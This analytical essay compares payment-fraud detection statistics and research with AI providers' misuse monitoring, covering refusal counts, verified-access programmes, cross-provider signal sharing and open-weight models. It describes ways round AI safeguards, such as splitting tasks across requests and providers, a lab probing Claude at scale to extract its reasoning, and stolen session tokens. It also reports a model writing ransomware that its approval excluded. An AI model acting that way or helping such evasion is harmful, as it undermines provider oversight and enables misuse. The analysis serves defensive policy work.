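
### How rare payment fraud is

The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It puts completed fraud at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023. That is about 0.002% of the value of all payments, but the rate varies a lot by type of payment:

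| Type of payment, 2024 | Fraudulent payments per million | Fraud per €100,000 paid |
|---|---|---|
| Card, online or otherwise remote | 680 | €91 |
| Card, in person | 30 | €7 |
| All card payments | 150 | €33 |
| Credit transfers between accounts | 20 | €1 |

Fraud is more than 20 times as common in online card payments as in card payments in shops, but a bank screening online payments still has to find about one fraud among 1,500 payments. These rates include only fraud that went through, so the rate among attempted payments is higher.

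Transfers have the lowest fraud rate but account for the most fraud by value, €2.5 billion compared with €1.3 billion for cards. The average fraudulent transfer was worth €2,155, and the average fraudulent card payment €76. Customers also have much less protection when they make a transfer. According to the EBA (2025), they bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into sending the money themselves. They bore 38% of the losses from card fraud.

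The value of fraud and the losses from fraud are separate statistics and can move differently. The value of card fraud in the EEA rose by 4% in 2024, while reported losses from it rose by 29%. Comparing countries or years therefore requires knowing which of the two each figure measures.

Criminals stole £1.28 billion through fraud in the UK in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which collects data from the trade body's member banks. Of this, £703 million was unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, and £576 million was authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into paying. Card fraud came to about 5.7p for every £100 spent, down from 8.4p in 2016.

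### Attempted, prevented and completed fraud

UK Finance also publishes the value of unauthorised fraud that banks prevented. Adding this to the losses gives the value of attempted fraud. For cards, the share that banks stopped has grown fairly steadily:

| Year | Card fraud prevented | Card fraud losses | Share of attempted value stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £986 million | £618 million | 61% |
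| 2018 | £1,126 million | £671 million | 63% |
| 2021 | £967 million | £525 million | 65% |
| 2024 | £1,191 million | £593 million | 67% |
| 2025 | £1,333 million | £595 million | 69% |

Attempted card fraud grew by 20% between 2016 and 2025, but losses fell slightly. Results differ by type of payment, and banks stopped 96% of attempted cheque fraud by value in 2025.

The 69% measures money, so it isn't quite the recall of the banks' monitors. Banks have good reason to check large payments more carefully than small ones. UK Finance counts a case only if someone lost money, so it doesn't report how many attempts were stopped. If the average prevented attempt were worth £500, banks would have stopped about 2.7 million attempts and missed 3.8 million, a recall of 41% by number. The prevented total may also count the same thief several times if they kept retrying a declined card.

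The average loss per case can fall while more people become victims. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of British cards that criminals used for remote purchases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, but the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, so total losses hardly changed. UK Finance attributes this drop in the average loss to stronger authentication.

Something similar has happened with instant transfers in the EU. Over about three years, the number of these transfers grew by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so the share of transfers that were fraudulent rose by almost 40%. The fraudulent share of their total value fell by about 9%, because the average fraud became smaller. The EBA and ECB warn that some of the data on transfers, particularly from Italy, is under revision.

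### Testing detectors on real transactions

Researchers can measure a detector's precision more directly if a bank or payment company gives them past transactions. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) used more than 75 million card transactions made over three years, of which about one in 500 was fraudulent. They set up their tests to resemble the work of a real fraud team.

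Investigators can check only a limited number of alerts a day, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues ranked cards by suspicion and measured precision among the top-ranked ones. This precision doesn't measure how much fraud investigators missed. If they check 100 cards and find fraud on 60, but 500 cards had fraud that day, they found only 12% of the cards with fraud.

They also tested the detector on transactions made after those it was trained on. Many studies instead split transactions between training and testing at random, which makes the task too easy because the detector may be trained on a thief's Thursday purchases and then scored on recognising the same thief's purchases from Wednesday.

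As at a bank, investigators quickly reported labels for the cards they had checked, while labels for all other cards came with the usual delay. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got better precision by training a separate model on each group and combining the scores than by training a single model on everything. The investigators' reports are few and cover only cards that already looked suspicious, so the far more numerous ordinary transactions can outweigh them in a single model.

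The same research group released a smaller set of 284,807 transactions from two days in 2013, 492 of them fraudulent, which has become a standard test for fraud detectors. A program that labels every transaction legitimate would be right 99.8% of the time on this data while catching none of the fraud. Two days of data also can't show whether a detector keeps working after criminals change their methods.

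### Honest payments that banks decline

The headline figures from UK Finance and the European authorities leave out legitimate payments that banks declined. Estimates of these mostly come from companies that sell fraud detection. In *Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2018) repeat the common industry estimates that only one in five transactions flagged as fraud is fraudulent and that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the previous year.

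The two estimates are at least compatible. Suppose 1,000 of every million online payments are fraud attempts and a bank stops 700 of them. If only one in five refusals is correct, the bank also refuses 2,800 honest payments, or about 0.28% of them. Someone who makes 65 online payments a year would have about a one in six chance of at least one wrong refusal. This assumes that wrong refusals are spread evenly, but they probably fall more heavily on some people, such as travellers and those who shop at unusual hours.

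Wedge and colleagues built a detector that used more than 100 patterns in a card's past behaviour, and compared it with a large bank's existing system on 1.85 million transactions that were not in its training data. Their detector raised 54% fewer false alarms. Much of the gain came from information about how the customer usually behaves, since the detector did almost as well when it updated the card's history only once a week. The gain might be smaller at a bank that already made good use of this history.

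Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Visa says it blocked nearly 85% more suspected fraud in the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. The increase could reflect better detection, more attempts by criminals, or a greater willingness to block honest customers. Visa also says that blocks it set up against known threats declined 134.3 million transactions in the second half of 2024, which it calls "presumed" fraudulent. Without knowing how many were honest, an outsider can't calculate the precision of the blocks.

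A vendor can also choose a flattering comparison, such as an outdated rival or a single client with unusually poor defences. Even an honest vendor has incomplete data, since declined payments produce no chargebacks.

### Money-laundering alerts

False alarms are a bigger problem in detecting money laundering (disguising criminal money as legitimate income). Banks use software to flag unusual activity, and staff review the alerts. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the authorities.

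The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year, the surveyed banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. If both rates applied to the same bank, 1,000 alerts would lead to 40 reports and one or two follow-ups.

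These rates only approximate precision, because police may use a report without contacting the bank, and some alerts that staff dismissed will have involved real crime. The institute also wants lighter rules, so it has a reason to emphasise wasted work. But the rates would have to be very wrong for most of the alerts to have been correct.

Banks have less data to learn from in detecting money laundering than in detecting card fraud, because customers don't report successful laundering the way cardholders report fraudulent charges. Regulators punish banks far more readily for missing suspicious activity than for over-reporting it, so banks have good reason to set low thresholds for flagging activity.

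### Structuring

One kind of laundering alert concerns structuring, which means splitting a transaction to avoid attention. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, so someone with $27,000 in cash could avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days.

Structuring, or splitting deposits to avoid the report, is a federal crime even if each deposit is legal on its own and the money was obtained legally. Prosecutors therefore have to prove the person's purpose. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had paid a casino debt with cashier's cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to show that a defendant knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid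 it.

To detect structuring, banks add up a customer's cash transactions within one business day, including those at different branches and those other people make on the customer's behalf, and file the ordinary report if the total exceeds $10,000. They also use monitoring software to find repeated deposits just below the limit over longer periods. If these look deliberate, the bank can file a suspicious activity report, and the law forbids it to tell the customer.

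The pattern is easy to recognise, but many people who produce it have done nothing else wrong. A restaurant may take in $9,000 every weekend, or its insurance may cover no more than $10,000 in cash on the premises. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which the tax service had seized money for suspected structuring, and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine in ten. The tax service had often seized it before hearing the owner's explanation. In 2019, Congress restricted such seizures to money that came from crime or that someone had structured to hide another crime.

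### From counterfeit cards to online fraud

A criminal can copy the fixed data on a magnetic stripe onto a blank card. A chip is much harder to copy because it produces a new code for each payment, but it doesn't protect purchases in which the customer only types in the card number.

The UK made chip cards with PINs standard in 2006. According to industry figures from the time, fraud losses from remote purchases rose from about £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008. Counterfeit fraud didn't fall at once, because criminals could use copied magnetic stripes in countries that hadn't yet introduced chips. As more countries adopted chips, counterfeit losses fell from about £170 million in 2008 to £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025. Remote purchases now account for 71% of British card fraud losses.

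Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because people were buying more online, but the American experience suggests that chips also contributed. In October 2015, the card networks made merchants without chip readers liable for counterfeit fraud. The US Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell between 2015 and 2016, while remote card fraud rose by about a third. Online sales grew by only about 15% that year.

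In the EEA, remote payments made up 28% of card spending by value in 2024 but 83% of card fraud. The EBA and ECB still say that chips limit the use of counterfeit cards.

### From stolen cards to deceived customers

European lawmakers responded to the rise in online fraud by requiring strong customer authentication, which uses at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. In 2024, card payments within the EEA made without this check had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. When the merchant's bank was outside the EEA, where the law may not require the check, the rate without it was three times as high by value. In Cyprus, fraud made up 0.011% of the value of authenticated card payments and 0.037% of the value of the rest in the first half of 2025, according to central bank figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives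 surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026).

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the check, because banks choose when to require it. The pattern is reversed for transfers, where authenticated payments have a higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB explain that banks tend to exempt safe transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts, and to require authentication for large or risky ones.

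Criminals may also look for payments that are exempt from authentication checks. Banks can skip the check for some small payments, up to a limit on their number or total value, and for remote payments that a risk model classifies as safe. In the second half of 2024, fraud made up about 0.11% of the value of exempt small remote card payments, only slightly more than the 0.091% for all remote card payments. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters aim for the exemptions, but they compare such rates with the 0.033% for all card payments, which are mostly made in shops. Remote payments that a risk model had classified as safe had a fraud rate of about 0.08%, surprisingly close to the 0.091% for all remote card payments, given that the models are supposed to pick out safer ones.

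The clearest change is that customers increasingly make the fraudulent payments themselves. Criminals who can't pass the check can persuade the customer to pass it for them. In the EEA, manipulation of the payer rose from 65% of transfer fraud by value in 2023 to 74% in 2024. That implies an increase from about €1.3 billion to nearly €1.9 billion, which accounts for essentially all the growth in transfer fraud, since all other transfer fraud stayed at roughly €0.7 billion.

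British figures show the same shift over a longer period. Between 2020 and 2025, losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 10%, while losses from authorised fraud rose by 37%. Criminals also trick people into revealing one-time codes, then use the codes to make a purchase or add the victim's card to a phone. UK Finance counts these thefts as unauthorised, so its figures somewhat understate how much fraud now depends on deception.

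Scammers have changed their methods within authorised fraud too. In 2020, more than half the losses came from redirection, in which the victim means to pay someone real, such as a solicitor, but receives a criminal's account details. Banks now check whether the name matches the account and show warnings, and by 2025 redirection accounted for less than a quarter of the losses. Over the same period, losses grew in scams where the victim means to pay the scammer, for example for a fake investment. Name checks don't help with these scams because the name matches the account.

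Many of these scams build up in stages:

| Type of scam, UK, 2025 | Cases | Payments per case | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 175,809 | 1.5 | £671 |
| Investment | 14,893 | 3.8 | About £14,900 |
| Romance | 6,335 | 9.7 | About £6,200 |

UK Finance says scammers often start with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the later, larger ones harder to detect. A monitor that compares each payment with the customer's past behaviour will come to treat the scammer as a regular payee. Victims can take years to realise what has happened, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began much earlier.

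Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the liability. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that an independent evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator found that fraud losses fell in the scheme's first year, by £73 million according to the article's headline. But UK Finance recorded a £92 million rise in authorised fraud in 2025. Both figures may be right, because UK Finance also includes payments abroad and those above the scheme's £85,000 limit, and it records a scam when a bank confirms it, which may be long after the first payment.

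### Card testing and longer delays

Visa is the main public source on the volume of card testing, including attempts that guess card details. It counted hundreds of millions of suspected attempts in the second half of 2024, 22% more than in the previous six months. The number of cards involved grew by only 8%, so attackers made about 13% more attempts per card. Visa attributes about $1.1 billion of later fraud in one year to these attacks. That is probably no more than about $3 per attempt, which is still profitable for someone whose program makes thousands of attempts an hour.

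Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) is more encouraging about the second half of 2025. Visa blocked 13% more separate attacks, and losses connected with them fell by 16% from a year earlier. The 13% can't be combined with the earlier 22%, which counts individual attempts rather than blocked attacks. Visa credits its defences for the lower losses, which is plausible, but some of the fraud may not have happened yet, given how long criminals can hold tested cards.

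Criminals who wait before spending have distorted another of Visa's measures. When a customer adds a card to a phone, the phone receives a token that substitutes for the card number. A thief who has obtained a one-time code can add the victim's card to the thief's own phone. Visa counts fraud as related to this step only if it happens within seven days of the token's activation. By that measure the fraud rate fell by 29% in 2024, but Visa concludes that criminals were increasingly waiting a week or longer before spending. It advises banks to be as strict with the first purchase on an old token as with a purchase just after activation.

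Criminals can also get card details from companies that hold many of them. According to The New Statesman, Visa linked outside service providers to 56% of the compromised card details it identified in the first half of 2026. Fraud incidents involving such providers rose 62% from the previous six months.

### Experiments with adaptive fraudsters

Historical data can't show how criminals would respond to a particular detector, so Carminati, Santini and colleagues in Milan simulated their responses in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020). They used real bank data to test several detectors against attackers who design each fraudulent transfer to look like the victim's normal activity. The more the attackers knew about a detector, the more often they evaded it, but they had some success even with little knowledge.

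Banks regularly retrain their detectors on recent data, which should help them catch new fraud methods. *Fraud Detection under Siege* (Paladini, Monti, Carminati and colleagues, 2023) found that retraining can also help the attacker. If a bank misses a fraud and the victim doesn't report it in time, the payment is labelled legitimate in the training data. The retrained detector is then less likely to flag similar payments, so the attacker can gradually increase the amounts.

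Paladini and colleagues got much better results when they altered honest transactions to resemble evasive frauds, labelled them as fraud and added them to the detector's training data in advance. In the best case, this stopped the simulated attackers from stealing anything. The researchers designed both the attacks and the defence, so criminals with different methods might do better.

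## Which lessons from payment fraud carry over to AI services

AI providers can borrow several of the payment industry's methods, but they should expect worse results. They learn about fewer of their mistakes, can't undo the harm from a missed case, and have no network connecting them. Their main advantage is that a conversation contains much more information than a charge.

| | Card payments | AI services |
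|---|---|---|
| Labels | Cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, often weeks later | Almost nobody reports a harmful answer |
| Reversibility | Banks can refund money and replace cards | Providers can't take back an answer |
| Tolerable losses | Banks accept some fraud as a cost of business | Providers can accept some spam, but not help with a biological weapon |
| Identity | Banks check who customers are before opening an account | Most accounts need little more than contact details |
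| View across companies | Card networks see requests from many merchants and banks | Each provider sees only its own traffic |
| Content | A few facts, such as amount and merchant | Whole requests and answers |
| Ways around the monitor | Nearly every charge needs the issuing bank's approval | People can run some capable models themselves |

### Labels, refunds and tolerable losses

A bank eventually hears about much of the fraud it missed. Someone who gets a harmful answer from an AI model wanted it and won't report it, and the victim usually can't tell that a model was involved. Providers therefore have to find missed cases through investigations and outside tips, which are too slow and patchy for retraining a monitor every week.

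AI providers may get better information than payment companies about the honest people they block. A declined charge never leads to a chargeback, so a payment company can't use chargebacks to check whether it was right to decline. But a researcher wrongly blocked by an AI provider can apply for an exemption and send evidence of legitimate work. Each approval suggests that earlier blocks on that account were mistakes. A provider that learned only from these approvals would keep loosening its safeguards, because it would hear about false alarms but hardly ever about the misuse it missed.

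A bank can approve a doubtful $5 charge and watch the card because it can repay the cardholder if necessary. An AI provider can take a similar risk on one piece of a split task, since one piece usually does little damage and the misuser still needs the others. It can't take that risk with an answer that is dangerous by itself.

The probability of misuse at which a provider should refuse a request depends on how much harm the request could cause. Suppose a wrong refusal costs €1 and a missed fraud costs €76, the average for fraudulent card payments in the EEA. Refusing makes sense once the chance of fraud is above about 1.3%. If a missed request could instead lead to €100 million of harm, the threshold falls to one in 100 million. No monitor can estimate probabilities that small, and a provider following this rule would refuse nearly every question about viruses. For the most dangerous subjects,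 it is therefore more practical to restrict whole topics and make exceptions for people the provider has vetted. For spam or fake reviews, a provider can weigh the likely losses from each request much as a bank does for payments.

### Identity, shared networks and content

Banks must identify their customers by law, but it is often easy to open an AI account under an invented identity. Kirk describes mass sign-ups in which attackers used disposable email addresses to create identities in bulk. In 2025, OpenAI introduced an ID check for organisations using its API, but an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check verified the organisation and not its individual users.

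AI services also lack a common identifier like a card number, which is the same at every shop. In the 2017 guessing study, Mastercard's network could detect guesses spread over many websites because they all used the same card number. Even if someone collected all the AI companies' traffic, they would still have to match people by their payment details, devices or writing.

The content of conversations partly makes up for this. A $5 donation looks the same whether a donor or a thief makes it, but a monitor can read what an AI user is building. Isak and Dressman suggest in *Magnet* that monitors keep separate scores for what users say they want and what they have obtained, so that a good cover story can't lower the second score. Payment systems have no equivalent of the first score, because a charge comes with no explanation. But reading conversations is far more intrusive than adding up charges.

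### Counting refusals and flags

The simplest method to borrow is the velocity rule, which in an AI service would count an account's refusals and classifier flags. It would catch users who keep rewording forbidden requests, such as the lab that sent Claude over 12,000 requests to find ways of extracting its reasoning. It would miss well-split tasks, which may never trigger a refusal, and users who probe from several accounts.

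Counting flagged conversations would mainly burden people whose honest work is close to the limits. Suppose a provider's classifiers flag 5% of a security researcher's conversations and 0.1% of an ordinary user's, and each has 60 conversations a month. If flags fell at random, a rule that selected anyone with at least three flagged conversations in a month would select about 58% of honest researchers but only one in 30,000 ordinary users. Comparing researchers with one another, as in peer group analysis, would be fairer, but the provider would first have to know who the researchers are.

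It also matters whether the rule counts rejected messages or conversations that contain one. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers had complained that Claude could reject even a simple follow-up if its safeguards objected to something earlier in the conversation. Counting every rejected message would then record one misunderstanding as several offences. Counting conversations would avoid this, but a determined misuser could make many attempts in one conversation and have them counted as a single offence.

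No published study tests whether a high count of refusals predicts later misuse. A provider could test this on its own records by checking how many refusals preceded the misuse it learned about from outside tips. It would have to leave out accounts it investigated because of their refusals, since including them would make the count seem more predictive than it is. Until someone does this, a provider can reasonably use a high count to choose which accounts to review, but the count alone is a poor reason to close an account.

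### Identity checks and trusted access

A step-up check on a card payment takes seconds and covers one purchase. Joining one of the programmes that AI companies run for security professionals is more like opening a special bank account. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme with the "know your customer" rules, which require banks to identify their customers, learn their normal activity and examine risky customers more closely.

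OpenAI's Daybreak programme makes its models refuse less security work for verified users. It launched in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must show a government ID and log in with a physical security key, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The first tier, Daybreak Blue, loosens safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but only the higher tier, Daybreak Red, loosens them on the more capable Astra.

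Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
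| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. A company's own red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, must document the company's security programme and confirm that someone in charge authorises each test. It must also show professional certificates, public work or an edited test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier.

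Biologists have fewer published rules to go by. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists approved biology researchers among the first groups with access to Mythos 5. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it again limited the model to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

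Identity checks make it much harder to use many accounts. The proof from Sun and colleagues assumes that attackers can always open another account that the provider can't link to the first, which is difficult if each account requires a different passport and a matching face. The checks should also make it harder to return after a ban.

However, the provider asks for identification only when someone wants sensitive help. A well-split task consists of requests that don't look sensitive, so an attacker could finish it without being asked for identification. Broad classifiers reduce this problem because they also stop many borderline requests, which forces the attacker to split the task more finely. To eliminate the problem, a provider would have to identify all its users.

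Neither company has published figures on whether its programme reduces misuse. Individual accounts are mixed. Helton was blocked after asking about a feature of the version-control program Git, and got approval a few days later. The approval still ruled out ransomware, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some anyway. That was in April 2026, before Anthropic introduced the current tiers. Another researcher, writing in AppSec Santa (2026), got approval three hours after a block and thought the block had been correct. They also suspected that Anthropic favoured people with published work tied to a known organisation.

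That kind of evidence is much harder for a talented student to provide than for an established consultant. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's higher tiers. OpenAI turns down individuals under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic also considers whether a country's laws could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Some honest applicants therefore can't qualify, whatever they prove about themselves.

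Verification can also fail for technical reasons. OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after finding an error in its own process, and told the users to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Judging by what happened with strong authentication of bank customers, some attackers will respond to verification by deceiving verified people or taking over their accounts.

### Sharing signals between providers

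A ban at one company doesn't stop someone from opening an account at another, and an attacker can send each company a different piece of a task. Shared warnings could help with both problems. They have helped at least once, when Anthropic found one of its published cases through a tip from OpenAI.

The main formal arrangement is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three subjects that it covers:

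- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as possible attackers and their methods
- model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

Members may use the information to profile attackers and improve misuse monitoring, but only for safety and security. By design, the agreement excludes more ordinary risks. It defines threats as attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, so it may not cover someone who builds a phishing kit from requests that a model answers without being manipulated.

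In practice, members seem to exchange mostly knowledge about attacks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve good or bad purposes. This helps each company improve its own monitor. But the update doesn't mention exchanging information about suspicious accounts, which companies would need to follow one person between services, or report how many attacks were stopped.

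The Forum says companies hold back information because they worry about penalties from regulators, legal liability and helping their competitors, and because it isn't always clear what the law lets them share. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American banks from liability, under certain conditions, when they share information about suspected money laundering. AI companies seem to have no equally clear protection for sharing information about misuse in general.

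AI developers also lack a common scale for risk. A bank that receives a Visa risk score of 95 knows where the transaction stands in Visa's ranking. Anthropic notes that AI developers haven't agreed on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak, and has proposed a framework for doing so. Without a common scale, one company might label an account "high risk" for activity that another would treat as a routine false alarm.

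Sharing flags between companies would also spread mistakes. If one in ten of a company's flags is correct, passing them all on would make nine honest people suspects elsewhere for every misuser. Companies could limit the damage by sharing only confirmed cases, or by sharing details such as stolen card numbers and identical prompts without naming anyone. This would catch fewer people, but one company's error wouldn't get someone blacklisted across the industry.

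More exchanges may follow. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes NVIDIA, has announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for a centre that would combine information on AI threats. The usefulness of either against staged misuse will depend on whether it can connect accounts at different companies.

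### Limits that loosen with a good record

A provider could give new accounts tight limits and relax them after months of harmless use. This would hinder people who create accounts in bulk and need to use them immediately, such as resellers of free trial credits. It would also inconvenience honest new users, such as a biologist who has just started a job.

Patient attackers can build a good record. If a subscription costs $20 a month, keeping 20 accounts in ordinary use for six months costs $2,400, which a state or a successful criminal group can easily afford. Less patient attackers can buy a hijacked account that already has a good record. Kirk found sellers advertising stolen session tokens together with software that checks whether they still work.

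No published test shows how well such limits work for AI services. The evidence from payments is discouraging, because scammers often start with small payments and card thieves have learned to wait before spending.

A provider could still safely give accounts with a good record some privileges, such as a higher request limit. But a good record shouldn't unlock help that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The provider can also cap how much credit an account builds up.

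The provider should also make the account harder to steal. OpenAI requires physical keys, but these don't stop a thief who has copied a session token. Other restrictions can help. Organisations using OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model can connect only from approved network addresses. Anthropic requires organisations in its programme to replace API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026, even its lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

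### Privacy and wrongful blocking

All four measures require a provider to keep some record of what people do. Anthropic says that data retention in its cyber programme lets it monitor for misuse and detect bad actors. This is a strong argument for keeping records on people who have asked for weaker safeguards, since they can do more damage and have agreed to the terms. The argument is weaker for the general public, most of whom will never attempt anything harmful.

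Businesses objected to Anthropic's broader 30-day retention rule because it made the strongest models hard to use with sensitive information, as Willing reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Customers who instead store the data in their own cloud can hold their own encryption keys and choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfers.

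This compromise protects businesses well, but probably makes it harder to detect a campaign spread over several customers, because each customer's data is stored separately. Until the arrangement is available, existing exemptions from data retention also apply in Anthropic's cyber programme, so some users with loosened safeguards are exempt. These users are at least among the customers whose identities Anthropic knows best.

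Civil-liberties arguments apply most strongly to ordinary users, who can't negotiate a contract. People ask AI models about illnesses, debts, crimes and beliefs that they wouldn't mention to a bank, and they may stop asking if they know someone may review the conversation. A company can also lose control of how others use its records. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. Identity checks increase the risk by attaching a real name to the record.

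Privacy law allows misuse monitoring but restricts it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data. It also requires companies to collect only the data they need and delete it when they no longer need it, and it restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. A 30-day log is therefore easier to justify than a profile covering several years, even though a slow campaign may only show up in the longer record. A provider could keep a short list of what each user has obtained and delete the conversations. But that list would still be personal data, and a reviewer couldn't check its accuracy without the original text.

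Both companies acknowledge that even approved security professionals will sometimes be blocked. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it also prevents honest applicants from finding and correcting mistakes. A second review by a different person would help and would give the provider some of the labels it lacks.

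### Models that people run themselves

A card thief has to send each charge through the bank that issued the card, but someone misusing AI can avoid providers by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to a model. Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem, because people with the weights can often undo that training. The open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

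Monitoring can therefore only control the extra ability that closed models provide, and that advantage lasts a matter of months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a separate estimate for cyber ability:

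| Source and date | Ability compared | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

The gap between open models and the leading ones changes with each release. Kimi trailed by 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew as time passed without a better open model. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities through most of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat. These estimates compare only publicly available models, and a general score may be a poor measure of a model's capacity for a specific kind of misuse.

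Limiting access to a model can give defenders a few months to fix weaknesses before attackers have an unguarded model of the same ability. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far when it argues that progress in open-weight models makes the debate over limiting access pointless. But defenders have to be quick. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

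Many misusers will also stay with hosted services. The largest open models need expensive hardware, and companies that host them for others can monitor their customers. In Anthropic's cases, people who found its newest safeguards too strict often moved to an older or competing hosted model.

Better open models also make split tasks harder to detect, because attackers need to send fewer pieces to a monitored service. Suppose a task has ten steps and the attacker's own model can do four of them. The provider sees the other six requests, and if each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they multiply the odds that the user is harmful by about 11. If the attacker's next model can do eight steps, the provider sees only two requests, which multiply the odds by just 2.25.

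As open models improve, strict blocking also protects less, but it hinders honest users just as much. If an open model can do what a hosted one refuses, misusers can switch to it, and so can defenders whose requests were refused. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The strictest checks make the most sense for help that no open model can yet give, and providers would have to review every few months what that help includes.
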